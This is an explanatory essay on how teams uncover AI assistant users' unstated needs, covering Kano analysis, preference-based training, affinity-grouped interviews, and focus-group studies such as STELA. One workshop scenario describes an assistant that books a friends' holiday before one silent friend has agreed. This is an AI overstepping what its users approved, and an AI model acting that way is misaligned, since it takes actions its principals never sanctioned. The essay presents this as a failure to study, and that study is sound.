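# How to find out what users need from an AI assistant but do not say

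## Unstated needs and why direct questions miss them

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or carries them out. Its users usually need more from it than they ask for. An *unstated need* is something a user needs from the assistant's behaviour but does not mention unless it is missing or someone draws it out. *Elicitation* means drawing out what people need, prefer or value. Market researchers and designers have long done this with interviews, group discussions and surveys. Companies that build assistants also learn from other sources, such as deliberate attempts to make a model fail and records of real conversations.

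Suppose a manager pastes in a twelve-page sales report and types "shorten this to one page". She does not say that the figures must stay the same, that the assistant must not invent anything, or that she wants to be told if an important caveat is cut. The report puts growth at 4.2 per cent and warns on page nine that two regions had not yet sent in their numbers. A one-page version that gives growth as "about 5 per cent" and omits the warning would meet the request as she typed it, but could cause her problems at the board meeting.

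Several words that people use interchangeably mean different things in this case. Her *request* is the sentence she typed. Her *intent* is the outcome she wants, a page that the board can read in five minutes and rely on. Her *expectations* are predictions that may be wrong, such as that the assistant will leave the numbers alone. A *preference* is a ranking of options, such as prose over bullet points. It is a stated preference if she reports it when asked, and a revealed preference if an observer infers it from what she picks or does. A *need* is how the assistant must behave for the page to serve her, whatever she says or predicts. A *value* is something that matters to her well beyond this report, such as not misleading colleagues, and it explains why she needs the caveat.

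In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) include the user's expectations in their definition of an assistant, so instructions alone do not settle what the assistant may do. It should avoid surprising the user, which means estimating how likely she thinks each way of carrying out the request is and avoiding those she would consider improbable. If an unexpected route looks better, the assistant should check with her first. The manager would think it improbable that "shorten" includes turning 4.2 into 5, so the assistant should not make that change, even though she never forbade it.

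Users can need things they do not expect, although this view gets a good deal right. Someone who has spent a year watching assistants invent figures will expect them to do it again, but she still needs the correct figures. Gabriel and colleagues do allow that a user's norms shift as she learns what the assistant can do, and that the interests of developers and society also count. But users' expectations are only evidence of what they need, and sometimes poor evidence.

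### Why people leave needs out

A manager may ask an AI assistant for a summary without saying that it must not make up figures. She takes this for granted, as she would with an accountant. If an interviewer asks what she wants from a summary, she will probably say "short" and "clear".

Her wish that the page should "sound like us" is different because it relies on *tacit* knowledge, which she has but can hardly put into words. She would notice at once a sentence that sounded wrong, but she cannot give the rule that separates it from a good one. *Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality* (Berger, Blauth and colleagues, 1993), a collection of product developers' experiences, similarly reports that customers' ideas about quality are often confused until someone helps to make them clear.

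Embarrassment can also keep a user from stating a need. Perhaps she does not know what "seasonally adjusted" means in her own report and would like the page to explain it without her having to admit that. She could state this need but would rather not, especially in front of colleagues.

Some needs do not exist yet when users are asked about them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a page, and it returns the page with a short note on what it cut. She had never thought of such a note, but now she wants one every time. Needs like this form during a conversation, so a questionnaire sent beforehand could not identify them. Because needs go unstated for different reasons, no single change to direct questions will reveal them all. Privacy may help with embarrassment, but it does not help with tacit knowledge, which people express more easily by reacting to examples.

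### Kano's model

A useful account of the needs people take for granted comes from Japanese quality management. In *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984) disputed the assumption that satisfaction simply rises with quality. They proposed two dimensions, how fully a product provides something and how satisfied the customer is, and tested the idea in consumer surveys about television sets and table clocks.

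Features differ in how their provision affects satisfaction. The more a product provides of a *performance* quality (Kano's term is "one-dimensional"), the more satisfied its users are; Berger and colleagues give a car's fuel economy as the example. A *must-be* quality, such as working brakes, angers users when it is absent but never lifts satisfaction above neutral when it is present. An *attractive* quality, such as a radio antenna that retracts by itself, pleases users when it is present but does not cause dissatisfaction when it is absent. For the manager, brevity is a performance quality, unaltered figures are a must-be quality, and the note about cuts is an attractive quality.

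According to *The Kano Model* (Sauerwein, Bailom and colleagues, 1996), customers usually demand performance qualities outright, but they don't mention must-be qualities, which they take for granted, or attractive ones, which they don't expect. An open question about wishes therefore brings up mostly performance qualities. Missing the must-be needs is the serious problem. Users don't notice these needs while the assistant meets them, so they have nothing to report until it fails to.

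Kano's questionnaire avoids this problem by asking how respondents would feel if the product had a feature and how they would feel if it did not. Each question has the same five possible answers: they like it, regard it as a must, don't care either way, can put up with it, or dislike it. Someone who likes the presence and dislikes the absence has a performance need. Someone who likes the presence and gives one of the three middle answers about the absence has an attractive need. Someone who gives a middle answer about the presence and dislikes the absence has a must-be need. The remaining combinations mean that the person is indifferent, wants the opposite, or has contradicted themselves. The second question is needed to distinguish a must-be need from indifference, so "What would you like the assistant to do?", which resembles only the first question, can miss must-be needs.

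Sauerwein and colleagues applied the method to skis, in a study with more than 1,500 customers. About half of the answers on edge grip put it in the must-be category, a third in performance, 7 per cent in attractive, and 10 per cent were indifferent. Writing $A$, $O$, $M$ and $I$ for the attractive, performance, must-be and indifferent shares, they summarise a feature with two numbers:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{A+O}{A+O+M+I}, \qquad \text{dissatisfaction} = -\frac{O+M}{A+O+M+I}.$$

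For edge grip these come to 0.40 and −0.83, so bad grip upsets skiers much more than good grip pleases them. Both figures are averages across skiers who differed, since experts treated grip as a must-be quality and novices treated it as a performance quality. The researchers found the feature by asking customers about their problems, and the most important one for most skiers was uncontrolled sliding on ice. They warn that asking only about desires tends to bring disappointing answers that the company already knows.

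Users of chat assistants show a roughly similar pattern. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports answers to two open questions, one about desired features and one about frustrations. Of 159 answers about desired features, 14 (8.8 per cent) named better factual accuracy, compared with 25 for image and video generation and 19 for memory across conversations. Yet in the 170 answers about frustrations, hallucination (plausible but false content) and censorship were the top two complaints, as one would expect if accuracy is a must-be need. The fit is loose, since accuracy was still the third most requested feature, perhaps because many of these users had already encountered false answers.

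Chapman and Callegaro (2022), in *Kano Analysis*, surveyed 10,638 people about phone features and concluded that the standard Kano questions are poor survey items. Respondents have to predict their feelings about a hypothetical product, and the answer options overlap, since a person can like, expect and tolerate a thing at once. When the researchers repeated one question a few seconds later, only 39 per cent of those who had answered "I expect it" did so again, and slightly more switched to "I like it". The switch matters because answering "like" to the first question rules out the must-be category.

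The retest is weaker evidence than the size of the survey suggests. The published percentages correspond to 29 people out of 74, and the feature tested was a phone's ability to recharge from light and motion, which hardly anyone has reason to expect. Chapman and Callegaro did not repeat the question for touch screens, which they had suggested as a possible must-have. Their result is still a good reason to distrust the scoring, particularly in small samples, but they think Kano's two dimensions are worth keeping.

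A more basic limit is that a questionnaire can cover only the features someone thought to include. Kano's questionnaire sorts needs that a team already suspects, and surveys about assistants have the same limit. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) takes this into account by comparing people's stated priorities with twelve measured features of the answers they reward, including five features that its survey never asked about.

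### How developers decide what an assistant should do

Most assistants did not get their behaviour from this kind of research. One early and influential starting point was the slogan "helpful, honest, and harmless", which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used to define an aligned system in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They chose the three criteria because these are simple and memorable and seem to capture most of what people want from an assistant, but they conceded that all three are ambiguous and can conflict. The manager's page is a small example, because they ask for answers that are as concise as possible under "helpful", and for accurate information with the proper degree of uncertainty under "honest". Whether the caveat deserves two lines out of forty depends on what she needs it for, which the criteria don't specify.

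To turn such criteria into behaviour, developers came to rely on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. In the interface that Askell and colleagues describe, people were usually told to pick the more helpful and honest answer. A second model learns to predict these picks and scores new answers. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score higher.

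The usual way to get from picks to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a number $r$ and sets

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the manager is shown two versions of her page. Version A is elegant and gives the figure as "about 5 per cent", while version B is clumsy and gives it as 4.2. Neither mentions the missing regions. She picks B, and the data record one preference for B over A.

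When a user picks answer B over answer A, her choice doesn't show her reason. She may have chosen B for its figure, but B may also have had shorter paragraphs, and the scoring model has to infer from thousands of other picks which difference mattered. If accurate answers tend to be long, the model may attribute some of users' preference for them to length.

Her choice also doesn't record how much she cared. In the formula, the strength of a preference depends only on how often people agree. If nine raters in ten choose B, the gap $r_B - r_A$ is $\ln 9$, about 2.2, whether those nine were appalled by A or barely noticed a difference. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so two bad answers produce the same kind of record as two good ones. Her need to hear about the caveat is not recorded unless some other pair happens to contain an answer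 that reports the cut.

Comparisons can reveal tacit needs that an interview would have trouble uncovering, because people can recognise a better answer without being able to describe it. Some developers also collect graded ratings or written comments, which partly show why people prefer an answer and how strongly. But the person picking is often not the user, and an annotator who has not read the sales report may well prefer version A. In a May 2024 post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, Jessica, a computer scientist, describes the common arrangement, in which annotators, often with no special experience, make a series of forced choices under loose criteria such as "most helpful". She contrasts this with user-centred design, which begins by trying to understand the users.

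Developers also write *specifications* that describe how an assistant should behave, and use them to train or test it. A *constitution* is a specification made of general principles. Written rules can include information that a pick between responses leaves out. For example, a rule might tell the assistant to report any caveat it cuts from a summary, and explain that readers may act on the summary alone. That explanation can guide the model in cases the rule's author did not foresee. But somebody has to know about the need before they can write the rule.

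### What alignment papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked whether research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has settled what it is eliciting. They started from four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment, and had two annotators read each one against a list of questions.

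Smart and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the papers neither define nor describe values, while 90 per cent treat values as measurable. Both can be true because 82 per cent use preferences as a proxy for values, typically preferences between paired answers, judged by people, other language models or both. Some 91 per cent do not name a particular group whose values the system should follow. Smart and colleagues add that many of the comparison datasets contain largely nonsensical conversations, so raters end up choosing the less absurd of two unrealistic answers.

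The review's choice of starting papers partly explains this. All four, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and the Askell paper, helped to establish training on preferences, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences as their basic data. The coding is also uneven. The review puts overall agreement between annotators at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures in its own table average about 70, possibly because the table predates some of the discussion that settled disagreements. Annotators agreed 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable but only 51 per cent on whether it treats them as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53 per cent of papers treat them as fixed deserves little weight. It still seems safe to conclude that, in the tradition the review covers, much of the work measures which of two answers somebody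 picked and treats that choice as a value.

### What to ask of a method

A team that wants to do better first has to ask which needs a method finds, and whose. A long list of performance wishes is easy to get but may contain none of the must-be needs, which drive users away when unmet. Expert and novice skiers disagreed even about something as basic as grip, and users of a general-purpose assistant have far less in common than skiers do. The time participants must give and the work needed to interpret what they say also matter, and often determine how many kinds of people a study can include.

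Last, the result has to be specific enough to guide training. "Users want accuracy" is of little use to a trainer, since a rater who had not seen the original would judge both versions of the manager's page accurate. If the finding is that users object to altered figures and unreported cuts, the rater knows to compare the page with the original.

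## Interviews sorted by affinity grouping

To find needs that people don't volunteer, a team can interview a few people at length about what they have done, and then compare the accounts. The team sorts a few hundred observations from the interviews into a handful of needs, usually by *affinity grouping*, which means putting similar observations together without choosing the groups in advance, and then naming the groups.

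### Asking about what happened

If interviewers ask "What do you want from an editing assistant?", users will give an opinion, probably about a performance quality such as speed. The prompt "Tell me about the last document you gave it" gets them to describe what happened. A lawyer might mention that she asked for a comma check and then reread the whole contract line by line. She thinks of this as being careful and would never list it as a wish, but it suggests that she can't rely on the assistant to leave the rest of the contract alone. People remember the one disaster and forget forty uneventful edits, so it is better to ask about the latest occasion than the most memorable one.

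The US government guide *Aligning around design goals* advises interviewers to prepare a list of topics, explain the purpose without biasing the answers, and then follow the participant's lead for an hour or two, returning to the list only when the talk strays too far. Silences give people room to elaborate. The guide also recommends asking "why is that" and "how do you do that" often. Asking how is a good way to learn about workarounds, which usually mean that something is missing.

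In *contextual inquiry*, the researcher watches people do their own work and asks about it as they go. This works well for finding tacit knowledge and habits too ordinary to mention. A researcher sitting beside the lawyer would see her open the old contract in a second window before reading the new one, and could ask what she is looking for. The method is slow, because a whole day may include only one relevant edit. It is also poor at finding embarrassing needs, since few people will ask an assistant about a rash or a resignation letter with a researcher watching.

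*Laddering* is an interview technique in which the interviewer repeatedly asks why something matters, to get from a requested feature to the need behind it. In an invented example, a charity's fundraiser asks for an undo button for every sentence. The interviewer asks why that would help, and she says she could keep the good edits and throw out the bad ones. Asked when she last wanted to do that, she says that on Tuesday the assistant tidied a grant application and she had to put one line back. She had written "we hope to report each quarter", and the assistant had changed it to "we will report each quarter". When the interviewer asks why that mattered, she says the funder would hold the charity to it, and the only person who writes its reports is part-time.

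She asked for an undo button, but she needs the assistant not to make promises on the charity's behalf. The button would not have protected her, because she can only undo a changed line if she notices it.

Asking about Tuesday mattered as much here as asking for reasons. Without a specific episode to describe, people answer "why" with generalities. If the interviewer had asked "why" once more, the fundraiser would probably have said "because our reputation matters", which is true of almost any charity and no use to someone training a model. People can also give a reason for nearly anything when asked, whether or not it was their reason at the time. The interviewer can at least check the fundraiser's account, because both versions of the line exist.

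### Kawakita's way of sorting

Affinity grouping comes from Jiro Kawakita, a Japanese geographer and anthropologist who had more field notes than he could make sense of. In *The KJ Method and my Dream towards the "Heuristic" Regional Geography* (1973), he recalls trying to file his note cards under an existing classification from an archive of writing on the world's cultures, but finding that this did not integrate them. Around 1951 he got the first hint of another approach, which he used for his observations on the Nepal Himalaya. By 1965 others were calling it the KJ method, after his initials, and it became popular first in management and engineering.

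The name now covers quite different methods. 18F's *KJ method*, a guide from a US government digital team, uses it for a 90-minute exercise in which people write down their priorities, group them and vote. This can settle a disagreement among colleagues, but it ranks their opinions, whereas Kawakita wanted to get new ideas from field data.

His first step is to write one concept on each label, usually as a full sentence. A note that reads "tone" is nearly useless a week later, but "the new tone was friendlier, and nobody at our firm writes like that" still makes sense to someone who missed the interview. In *User Centered Design, Extracting the VoC through The Lens of Affinity Diagrams*, Rodriguez (2025) advises writing notes in the first person, as the customer would speak, and expects 200 to 300 of them. A sentence with two observations should become two notes, because the observations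 may belong in different groups.

The sorters then spread the notes out at random, read them, and move together any two that seem to belong together, without using a list of categories. *Philosophy and Methodology of Clustering in Pattern Mining* (Iba, Yoshikawa and Munakata, 2017) translates passages from Kawakita's books in which he insists that groups must grow from small to large. He warns against looking over the notes and declaring that they fall under market research, quality control and labour management. A sorter who does this learns nothing from the groups. The equivalent for AI assistants would be to start with the categories "helpful", "honest" and "harmless".

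Teams disagree about whether people should talk while sorting notes. The University of Glasgow's *Affinity mapping* guide tells participants to group notes in silence for 45 to 60 minutes and discuss the groups afterwards, and it warns against letting hierarchies influence the result. Iba and colleagues have sorters always talk while moving a note and recall the episode behind it, so that they don't match notes by their surface wording. Their example involved the head of a laboratory and 14 of his students, so his rank could have influenced the sorting. When one sorter has authority over the others, it seems better to sort in silence first and discuss the groups afterwards.

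Kawakita wanted sorters to go by feeling first and use logic second. Once a small group has formed, they reread every note in it, ask why these notes belong together, and take out any that don't. This catches what Rodriguez calls keyword matching, where two notes end up together only because they share a word. Notes can also belong together without sharing an important word. When Iba and colleagues sorted advice on giving presentations, they put "look at the entire audience" next to a note about not hiding behind the podium. Both are about being aware of the people watching. The team took seven hours to sort its 207 notes into 40 groups, and a later set of 360 notes took 20 hours.

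The sorters then give each group a name, which should be as close as possible to what users would say. "It changed what I'd promised" is better than "semantic fidelity", because the fundraiser could tell the team whether that name is right. The sorters then group the names the same way they grouped the notes. Rodriguez keeps the lower-level names concrete and allows an abstract one only at the top.

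Some notes fit no group, and the sorters should leave them ungrouped. In *Labeling the Phrases of a Conversational Agent with a Unique Personalized Vocabulary* (2020), a team sorted the phrases of the chatbot Rinna in this way. If the sorters could not agree on whether a phrase belonged with its nearest neighbour, they kept it as a group of one. A stray note may be noise, but researchers should expect some of the needs that people take for granted to turn up only once, from the one participant for whom the assistant failed.

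### A worked example

Suppose a team has interviewed five people who use an assistant to edit documents. These 15 invented notes come from their accounts of recent edits.

| | Who | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyer | I asked it to fix the commas and it changed "shall" to "will". |
| 2 | Lawyer | I read the whole contract again afterwards, line by line. |
| 3 | Lawyer | The new tone was friendlier, and nobody at our firm writes like that. |
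| 4 | Fundraiser | It turned "we hope to report each quarter" into "we will report each quarter". |
| 5 | Fundraiser | It told me it had "improved the flow", which could mean anything. |
| 6 | Fundraiser | A trustee said our appeal letter read as if an agency had written it. |
| 7 | Nurse | The tone of the dosage line got softer: "must" became "should". |
| 8 | Nurse | It corrected the grammar in something a patient had said. |
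| 9 | Nurse | I keep the old version open in another window. |
| 10 | Student | It took the "may" out of my main claim. |
| 11 | Student | I paste in one paragraph at a time so it can't touch the others. |
| 12 | Student | I put my own clumsy opening back because it sounded like me. |
| 13 | Manager | I told it to leave the figures alone and then checked them anyway. |
| 14 | Manager | I turned down a good edit because I couldn't tell what else came with it. |
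| 15 | Manager | I do my editing on the train, where the signal keeps dropping. |

A sorter might begin by putting notes 1 and 10 together, because in both the assistant changed a small but important word, and then add notes 4 and 7. Note 7 could have gone with note 3, since both mention tone, but the nurse isn't complaining about style. A nurse who reads "should" may think the dose is optional.

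The sorters call this group "It changed what I meant" and add note 8. When they reread the group, they see that note 8 doesn't fit the name, because the correction didn't change the patient's meaning. It changed the patient's own words, which the nurse had no right to alter. The sorters decide that all five notes are about words the user was not free to change, and rename the group "It changed words that had to stay".

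Notes 2, 9, 11 and 13 describe precautions and form the group "I guard the document myself". Notes 5 and 14 form the group "I can't tell what it did", and notes 3, 6 and 12 form "It doesn't sound like us". Note 15 stays on its own.

At the next level, the sorters group the precautions with "I can't tell what it did", reasoning that people guard a document because they can't see the changes. That leaves three needs. Users need the assistant to keep words that carry a commitment, a claim or someone else's speech, to show them everything it changed, and to keep the text sounding like them. None of the five interviewees asked for a list of changes, and four of the six notes that support the need to see changes describe only what people did.

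The team can now write a rule. When a user asks only for corrections to spelling, punctuation or grammar, the assistant corrects those errors, leaves quotations untouched, and lists any other change it would suggest instead of making it. To test this, someone plants comma errors in documents that also contain an ungrammatical quotation and words such as "shall" and "may", asks the assistant for corrections, and compares the original and the result word by word. The assistant fails if it changed anything other than the planted errors.

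The rule covers the first need and, for this kind of request, most of the second. It does little for the third, because someone who asks for a rewrite wants the wording to change, and a word-by-word comparison can't show whether the student's new opening sounds like her.

### Studies of conversational systems

In October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Ekaterina Svikhnushina and Pearl Pu interviewed 18 people for *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots* (2020). They chose people with little experience of chatbots so that the flaws of existing products would not influence what they hoped for. Seventeen knew voice assistants such as Siri, but ten of those had stopped using them. The interviews lasted about 40 minutes. The first 15 minutes covered participants' backgrounds, recent conversations with other people and any use of chatbots. The remaining 25 covered what they would want from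 an emotionally aware chatbot and what might worry them about one. The researchers recruited until *saturation*, the point at which further participants add few or no new needs.

Svikhnushina wrote up the notes after each interview, sorted them all at the end, and reviewed the result with Pu. The notes fell into three large themes: what makes a chatbot seem natural, what worries people, and where they would use a chatbot. About 400 notes, more than half of those in the initial diagram, were about emotional awareness, and she sorted these again into smaller groups.

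The most useful finding is that participants wanted a chatbot to match their emotion only when they were happy, although many technical papers of the time aimed for chatbots to match users' emotions. When participants were sad or lonely, they wanted compassion and interest, and when they were frustrated, they wanted someone to listen without judging. Besides sympathy, they expected a specific response, such as advice or a change of subject. Developers could have used this finding directly to decide which replies to stop rewarding.

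The figure of 400 notes means much less. It is a poor measure of how much people care about emotion, because the interviewers spent most of each session asking about emotionally aware chatbots, after getting participants to think about their conversations with other people. If they had spent those 25 minutes on mistakes, the largest pile would probably have been about mistakes. The finding that 16 of the 18 participants were interested in such chatbots has the same problem, and Svikhnushina and Pu don't explain why the other two weren't.

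*Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that infer what their users think, want or feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The researchers held 13 two-hour online workshops with 26 people who build AI products in the United States, each pairing an engineer with a designer. Each pair chose one of six short stories in which an assistant misreads someone. In one, three friends are planning a holiday with an AI assistant. Two excitedly agree to its itinerary while the third, Lily, stays quiet, and the assistant announces that it has booked everything. Pairs who chose this story listed what Lily might be thinking, brainstormed ways for the assistant to detect it, drew a four-frame storyboard of a better outcome, and discussed how realistic it was.

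The researchers used affinity grouping only for the sticky notes and storyboards. Two of them grouped this material and merged their results into seven themes of mental states, with 20 subthemes. They analysed the transcripts by *coding*, which means labelling passages so that they can be compared. This gave them 65 codes, then 11 themes, and finally three recommendations: an assistant should interpret people's states of mind in their social setting, keep up as those states change, and allow for differences between individuals. One designer pointed out, for example, that a raised voice means anger in one person but not in another.

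These are practitioners' ideas about users, which is a good reason not to count them as users' needs. Some participants acknowledged this difference. One user researcher said that people in her interviews ask for many kinds of clever help, but that things get messy once they understand it would take cameras in their homes. Another participant, after designing an assistant that could look at Lily's health records, said that a friend could just ask her.

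The set-up also pushed the pairs towards surveillance. The researchers picked stories in which the assistant fails because it misreads someone's mental state, and the storyboard template reserved its second frame for the assistant collecting information and its third for inferring the right mental state, so it is not surprising that the storyboards are full of cameras, heart-rate data and message histories. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of theory of mind steered the discussion. I am more impressed that all three pairs who chose the holiday story had the assistant suggest alternatives instead of booking, which the template did not require. Suggestions or requests for confirmation were common across all the storyboards. Lily needs the assistant to wait until everyone has agreed, and it can do that without reading her face.

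In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), Joy, Ammari and Sheehan interviewed nine people who had paid for an AI assistant. Some owned a Rabbit R1 or a Humane AI Pin, two early AI devices, and others subscribed to Ohai, which manages household calendars, or Docus, which gives medical guidance. The researchers coded the hour-long interviews and kept comparing passages. Like affinity grouping, which they did not use, this method builds categories from the material. They ended with three kinds of uncertainty: what the assistant can do, how to get it to do it, and what part it should play in someone's social life.

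These participants could describe real failures, which makes their accounts more useful than the hopes from 2019. The Docus subscriber complained that Docus kept asking for information he had already given. A Rabbit owner said the device didn't remember his preferences, and he had become so used to spelling out his needs that he now did it with people too. Memory was the second most requested feature in the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey, so it was hardly a hidden need, but the interviews also show how forgetting affects the user.

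The same Rabbit owner, a nurse with ADHD, had worked out his own way to write up patient records. He made recordings on the Rabbit and uploaded them to ChatGPT, which wrote the summaries. He said he could now get through 12 patients in an hour. A survey about the Rabbit's features would have missed this, because neither product offered the whole process. His account illustrates why interviewers should ask how people do things.

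The Docus subscriber also asked about a drug interaction, and the assistant told him to see a doctor. He wanted it to be more proactive, even if that meant reading disclaimers or giving it more data. Joy and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, because users want medical assistants to be both cautious and forthcoming, but the two may be compatible. He seems to have wanted an answer that stated how uncertain it was. An interviewer might have checked this by asking what he did after that reply.

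### How far to trust the groups

The groups depend on who sorts the notes. A screen designer sorting the 15 notes above may put 9, 11 and 15 together as "how I set up my work". Her team would then build a side-by-side view of the two versions and never write a rule about "shall" and "will". Neither grouping is wrong. Even the first sorters could have put the precautions under "It changed words that had to stay", since people may guard a document because the assistant changes it, whether or not they can see the changes.

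A group's name matters as much as what goes in it. Svikhnushina and Pu's table of expected responses lists "disengagement" as the response to anger, so a developer who read only the table would build a chatbot that withdraws from angry users. But one participant they quote on anger wanted chatbots to teach people to manage it, and another wanted the bot to calm an angry user down by warning, "If you don't calm down, I will turn off". "Calming" would suit both quotations at least as well.

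Analysts also tend to find what they already know. Svikhnushina and Pu sorted their participants' expectations under empathy, social skills and self-regulation, three of the five parts of a standard psychological model of emotional intelligence. They dropped the other two because those seemed to require consciousness. Joy and colleagues' early themes included minimising distractions and mistake-proofing, which sound like user needs, but their final categories, the three uncertainties, match one of the two theories they brought to the interviews. In the 2026 workshops, participants had a published list of seven kinds of mental state in front of them while they wrote their notes, which the researchers later sorted into seven themes. The matching number may be a coincidence, but the list almost certainly had some effect.

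Kawakita accepted that "data are never facts", because someone always observes and processes them. He welcomed subjective suggestions as long as the author showed the grounds for them, so that readers could agree or object. I think this is a fair defence of the method as a source of ideas, but it requires showing the notes, and research papers usually print only a diagram and a selection of quotations.

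Iba and colleagues report that the method has never failed to reach a conclusion, provided that people put in enough time. This is more worrying than they intended, because if sorters always end up with groups, having groups is no evidence that the material contained any. It would be better evidence if notes from a few interviews left out of the sorting fit the finished groups without much forcing.

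Small samples don't give useful frequencies either. Svikhnushina and Pu recruited their 18 participants through personal referrals, and 16 were interested. Even with a random sample and perfectly neutral questions, that result would be compatible with interest among anywhere from about 67 to 97 per cent of the population, using a standard 95 per cent interval. Counting notes is worse than counting people, since one talkative participant can account for all the notes in a group. An interview study can show that somebody has a need and describe it in detail, but a team needs another method to find out how many people share it.

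Leading questions are harder to detect afterwards. If an interviewer asks, "Would you like it to notice when you're upset?", most people will politely say yes, and the note will read "I'd like it to notice when I'm upset". No sorter can tell that note from one that a participant volunteered. The simplest precaution is to write the question on the back of each note, so that sorters can see which groups consist entirely of answers to leading questions. They still won't know whether the need is real, since a question can help people discover a genuine need.

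One standard safeguard is to have two people sort the notes independently and compare the results. They can count the pairs of notes on which they agree, either by putting both notes in the same group or by keeping them apart. This overstates their agreement. The 15 notes make 105 pairs, and the grouping above puts only 20 of them together, so a second sorter who grouped nothing would still agree with it on the other 85, or 81 per cent. The count therefore needs a correction for agreement by chance. Often agreement can't be calculated at all. The team that sorted Rinna's phrases worked together for about four hours and could not calculate it, because the method had them talking throughout. Two sorters from the same company may also agree because they share habits of thought. *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026) proposes using language models as sorters to remove the analyst's bias, although a model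 has learned familiar categories too.

A second safeguard is to ask participants whether they recognise the groups. This works well for group names, since the nurse will know whether "It changed words that had to stay" describes what happened to her. It works less well for needs that the researchers inferred from behaviour, because asking the manager whether he needs a list of changes is a direct question again, with the usual problems. Some researchers let participants write and group the notes themselves, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) did in its workshops on checking AI grading. This keeps the headings in the participants' own words, but people who sort together can persuade each other to accept a theme.

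The third safeguard is to search for counterexamples. If the team has concluded that users need their words left alone, it rereads the transcripts for anyone who was glad of an unrequested change. Joy and colleagues report a counterexample to a different need: one subscriber valued Ohai because it stuck to organising, while others hoped for something more like a companion. Searching for counterexamples takes the least effort of the three safeguards and is probably the best, since it can show that only some users have a need. But it can only find objections from people the team interviewed, on subjects that came up.

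Sorting interviews by affinity doesn't show what people who weren't interviewed need. All nine participants in Joy and colleagues' study were men, and subscribers had to prove that their subscription was still active. That requirement excluded anyone who had cancelled because the assistant failed at something basic, and those people are the most likely to know which needs the others take for granted.

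## Group discussions of an assistant's answers

In a *focus group*, several people discuss the same material with a moderator. They can object to particular words in an assistant's answers and, unlike people interviewed one at a time, dispute each other's objections. Suppose a lawyer and a charity's fundraiser both call an edited letter "unprofessional". The lawyer means it is too chatty, and the fundraiser means it is so slick that an agency might have written it. Someone sorting notes from separate interviews could easily treat the two remarks as the same complaint. In a group, each would hear the other's reason and say that she had meant something else.

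Reacting to answers also helps people express tacit needs. But whoever chooses the answers also chooses much of what the group will talk about.

### From comments to rules

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) report on eight online focus groups they ran for Google DeepMind between December 2022 and March 2023. They held two sessions with each of four communities that have a history of marginalisation in the United States, with 44 participants in all: female-identifying people (12), Latina, Latino or Latinx people (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asians (12).

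The researchers asked experts on hateful speech to list themes for each community, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. They then had a language model write conversations in which a user steers a chatbot towards each theme. They picked six to ten conversations for a session from the hundreds generated per theme, leaving out answers that were plainly harmless or very toxic because they wanted cases that people might argue about.

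In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. The chatbot first says the user would probably be eligible. When the user mentions five years' work as a software engineer, it says no, because the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants objected that it had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying. One wanted it to admit that it couldn't judge the case and to refer the user to someone who could, which few people would think to include if asked to list what they want from a chatbot.

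Before each session, participants spent about half an hour privately rating how appropriate the answers were on a seven-point scale and giving their reasons. A professional moderator then led a 90-minute discussion of the same answers. After discussing each answer, participants rated it again without seeing each other's ratings. Each session had five or six people and covered about eight answers, so each person had roughly two minutes to talk about each one.

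Two of the researchers separately went through the notes and transcripts and turned complaints and suggestions into rules. For example, a participant's complaint that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. The two researchers kept every rule either had found, merged similar ones, and ended up with 38. Outside experts then checked the wording against what participants had said.

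Merging rules can change their meaning. Three communities had asked the chatbot not to make assumptions about users or what they want. The merged rule forbids it to assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions "unless explicitly stated". Taken literally, this would stop an assistant from inferring that a manager who types "shorten this" wants her figures left unchanged. The participants were objecting to bad guesses, and they might well have rejected a ban on all guessing if someone had shown them its effects.

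Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules from their focus groups with those that developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, seven of which appear below. A rule could belong to several categories, so the 38 focus-group rules make 47 entries in all.

| Category | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
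|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5 (11%) | 25 (30%) | 9 (38%) | 11 (73%) |
| Honest | 5 (11%) | 13 (16%) | 5 (21%) | 0 |
| Impartial | 10 (21%) | 0 | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Helpful | 9 (19%) | 4 (5%) | 4 (17%) | 1 (7%) |
| Humble | 6 (13%) | 4 (5%) | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Factual | 5 (11%) | 2 (2%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (7%) |
| Rights-respecting | 0 | 9 (11%) | 0 | 2 (13%) |

The developers put more weight on avoiding harm, while participants put more weight on impartiality, useful context, and humility. Humility here means allowing for uncertainty and not making unfounded assumptions.

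Part of this difference comes from the choice of answers. The researchers had removed the most toxic ones, so little prompted participants to ask for a rule against threats or slurs. People would rarely say unprompted that a chatbot should not threaten its users, because this is a must-be need. Conversations about stereotypes were also unlikely to bring up the long-term dangers of AI, which only the Claude rules mention.

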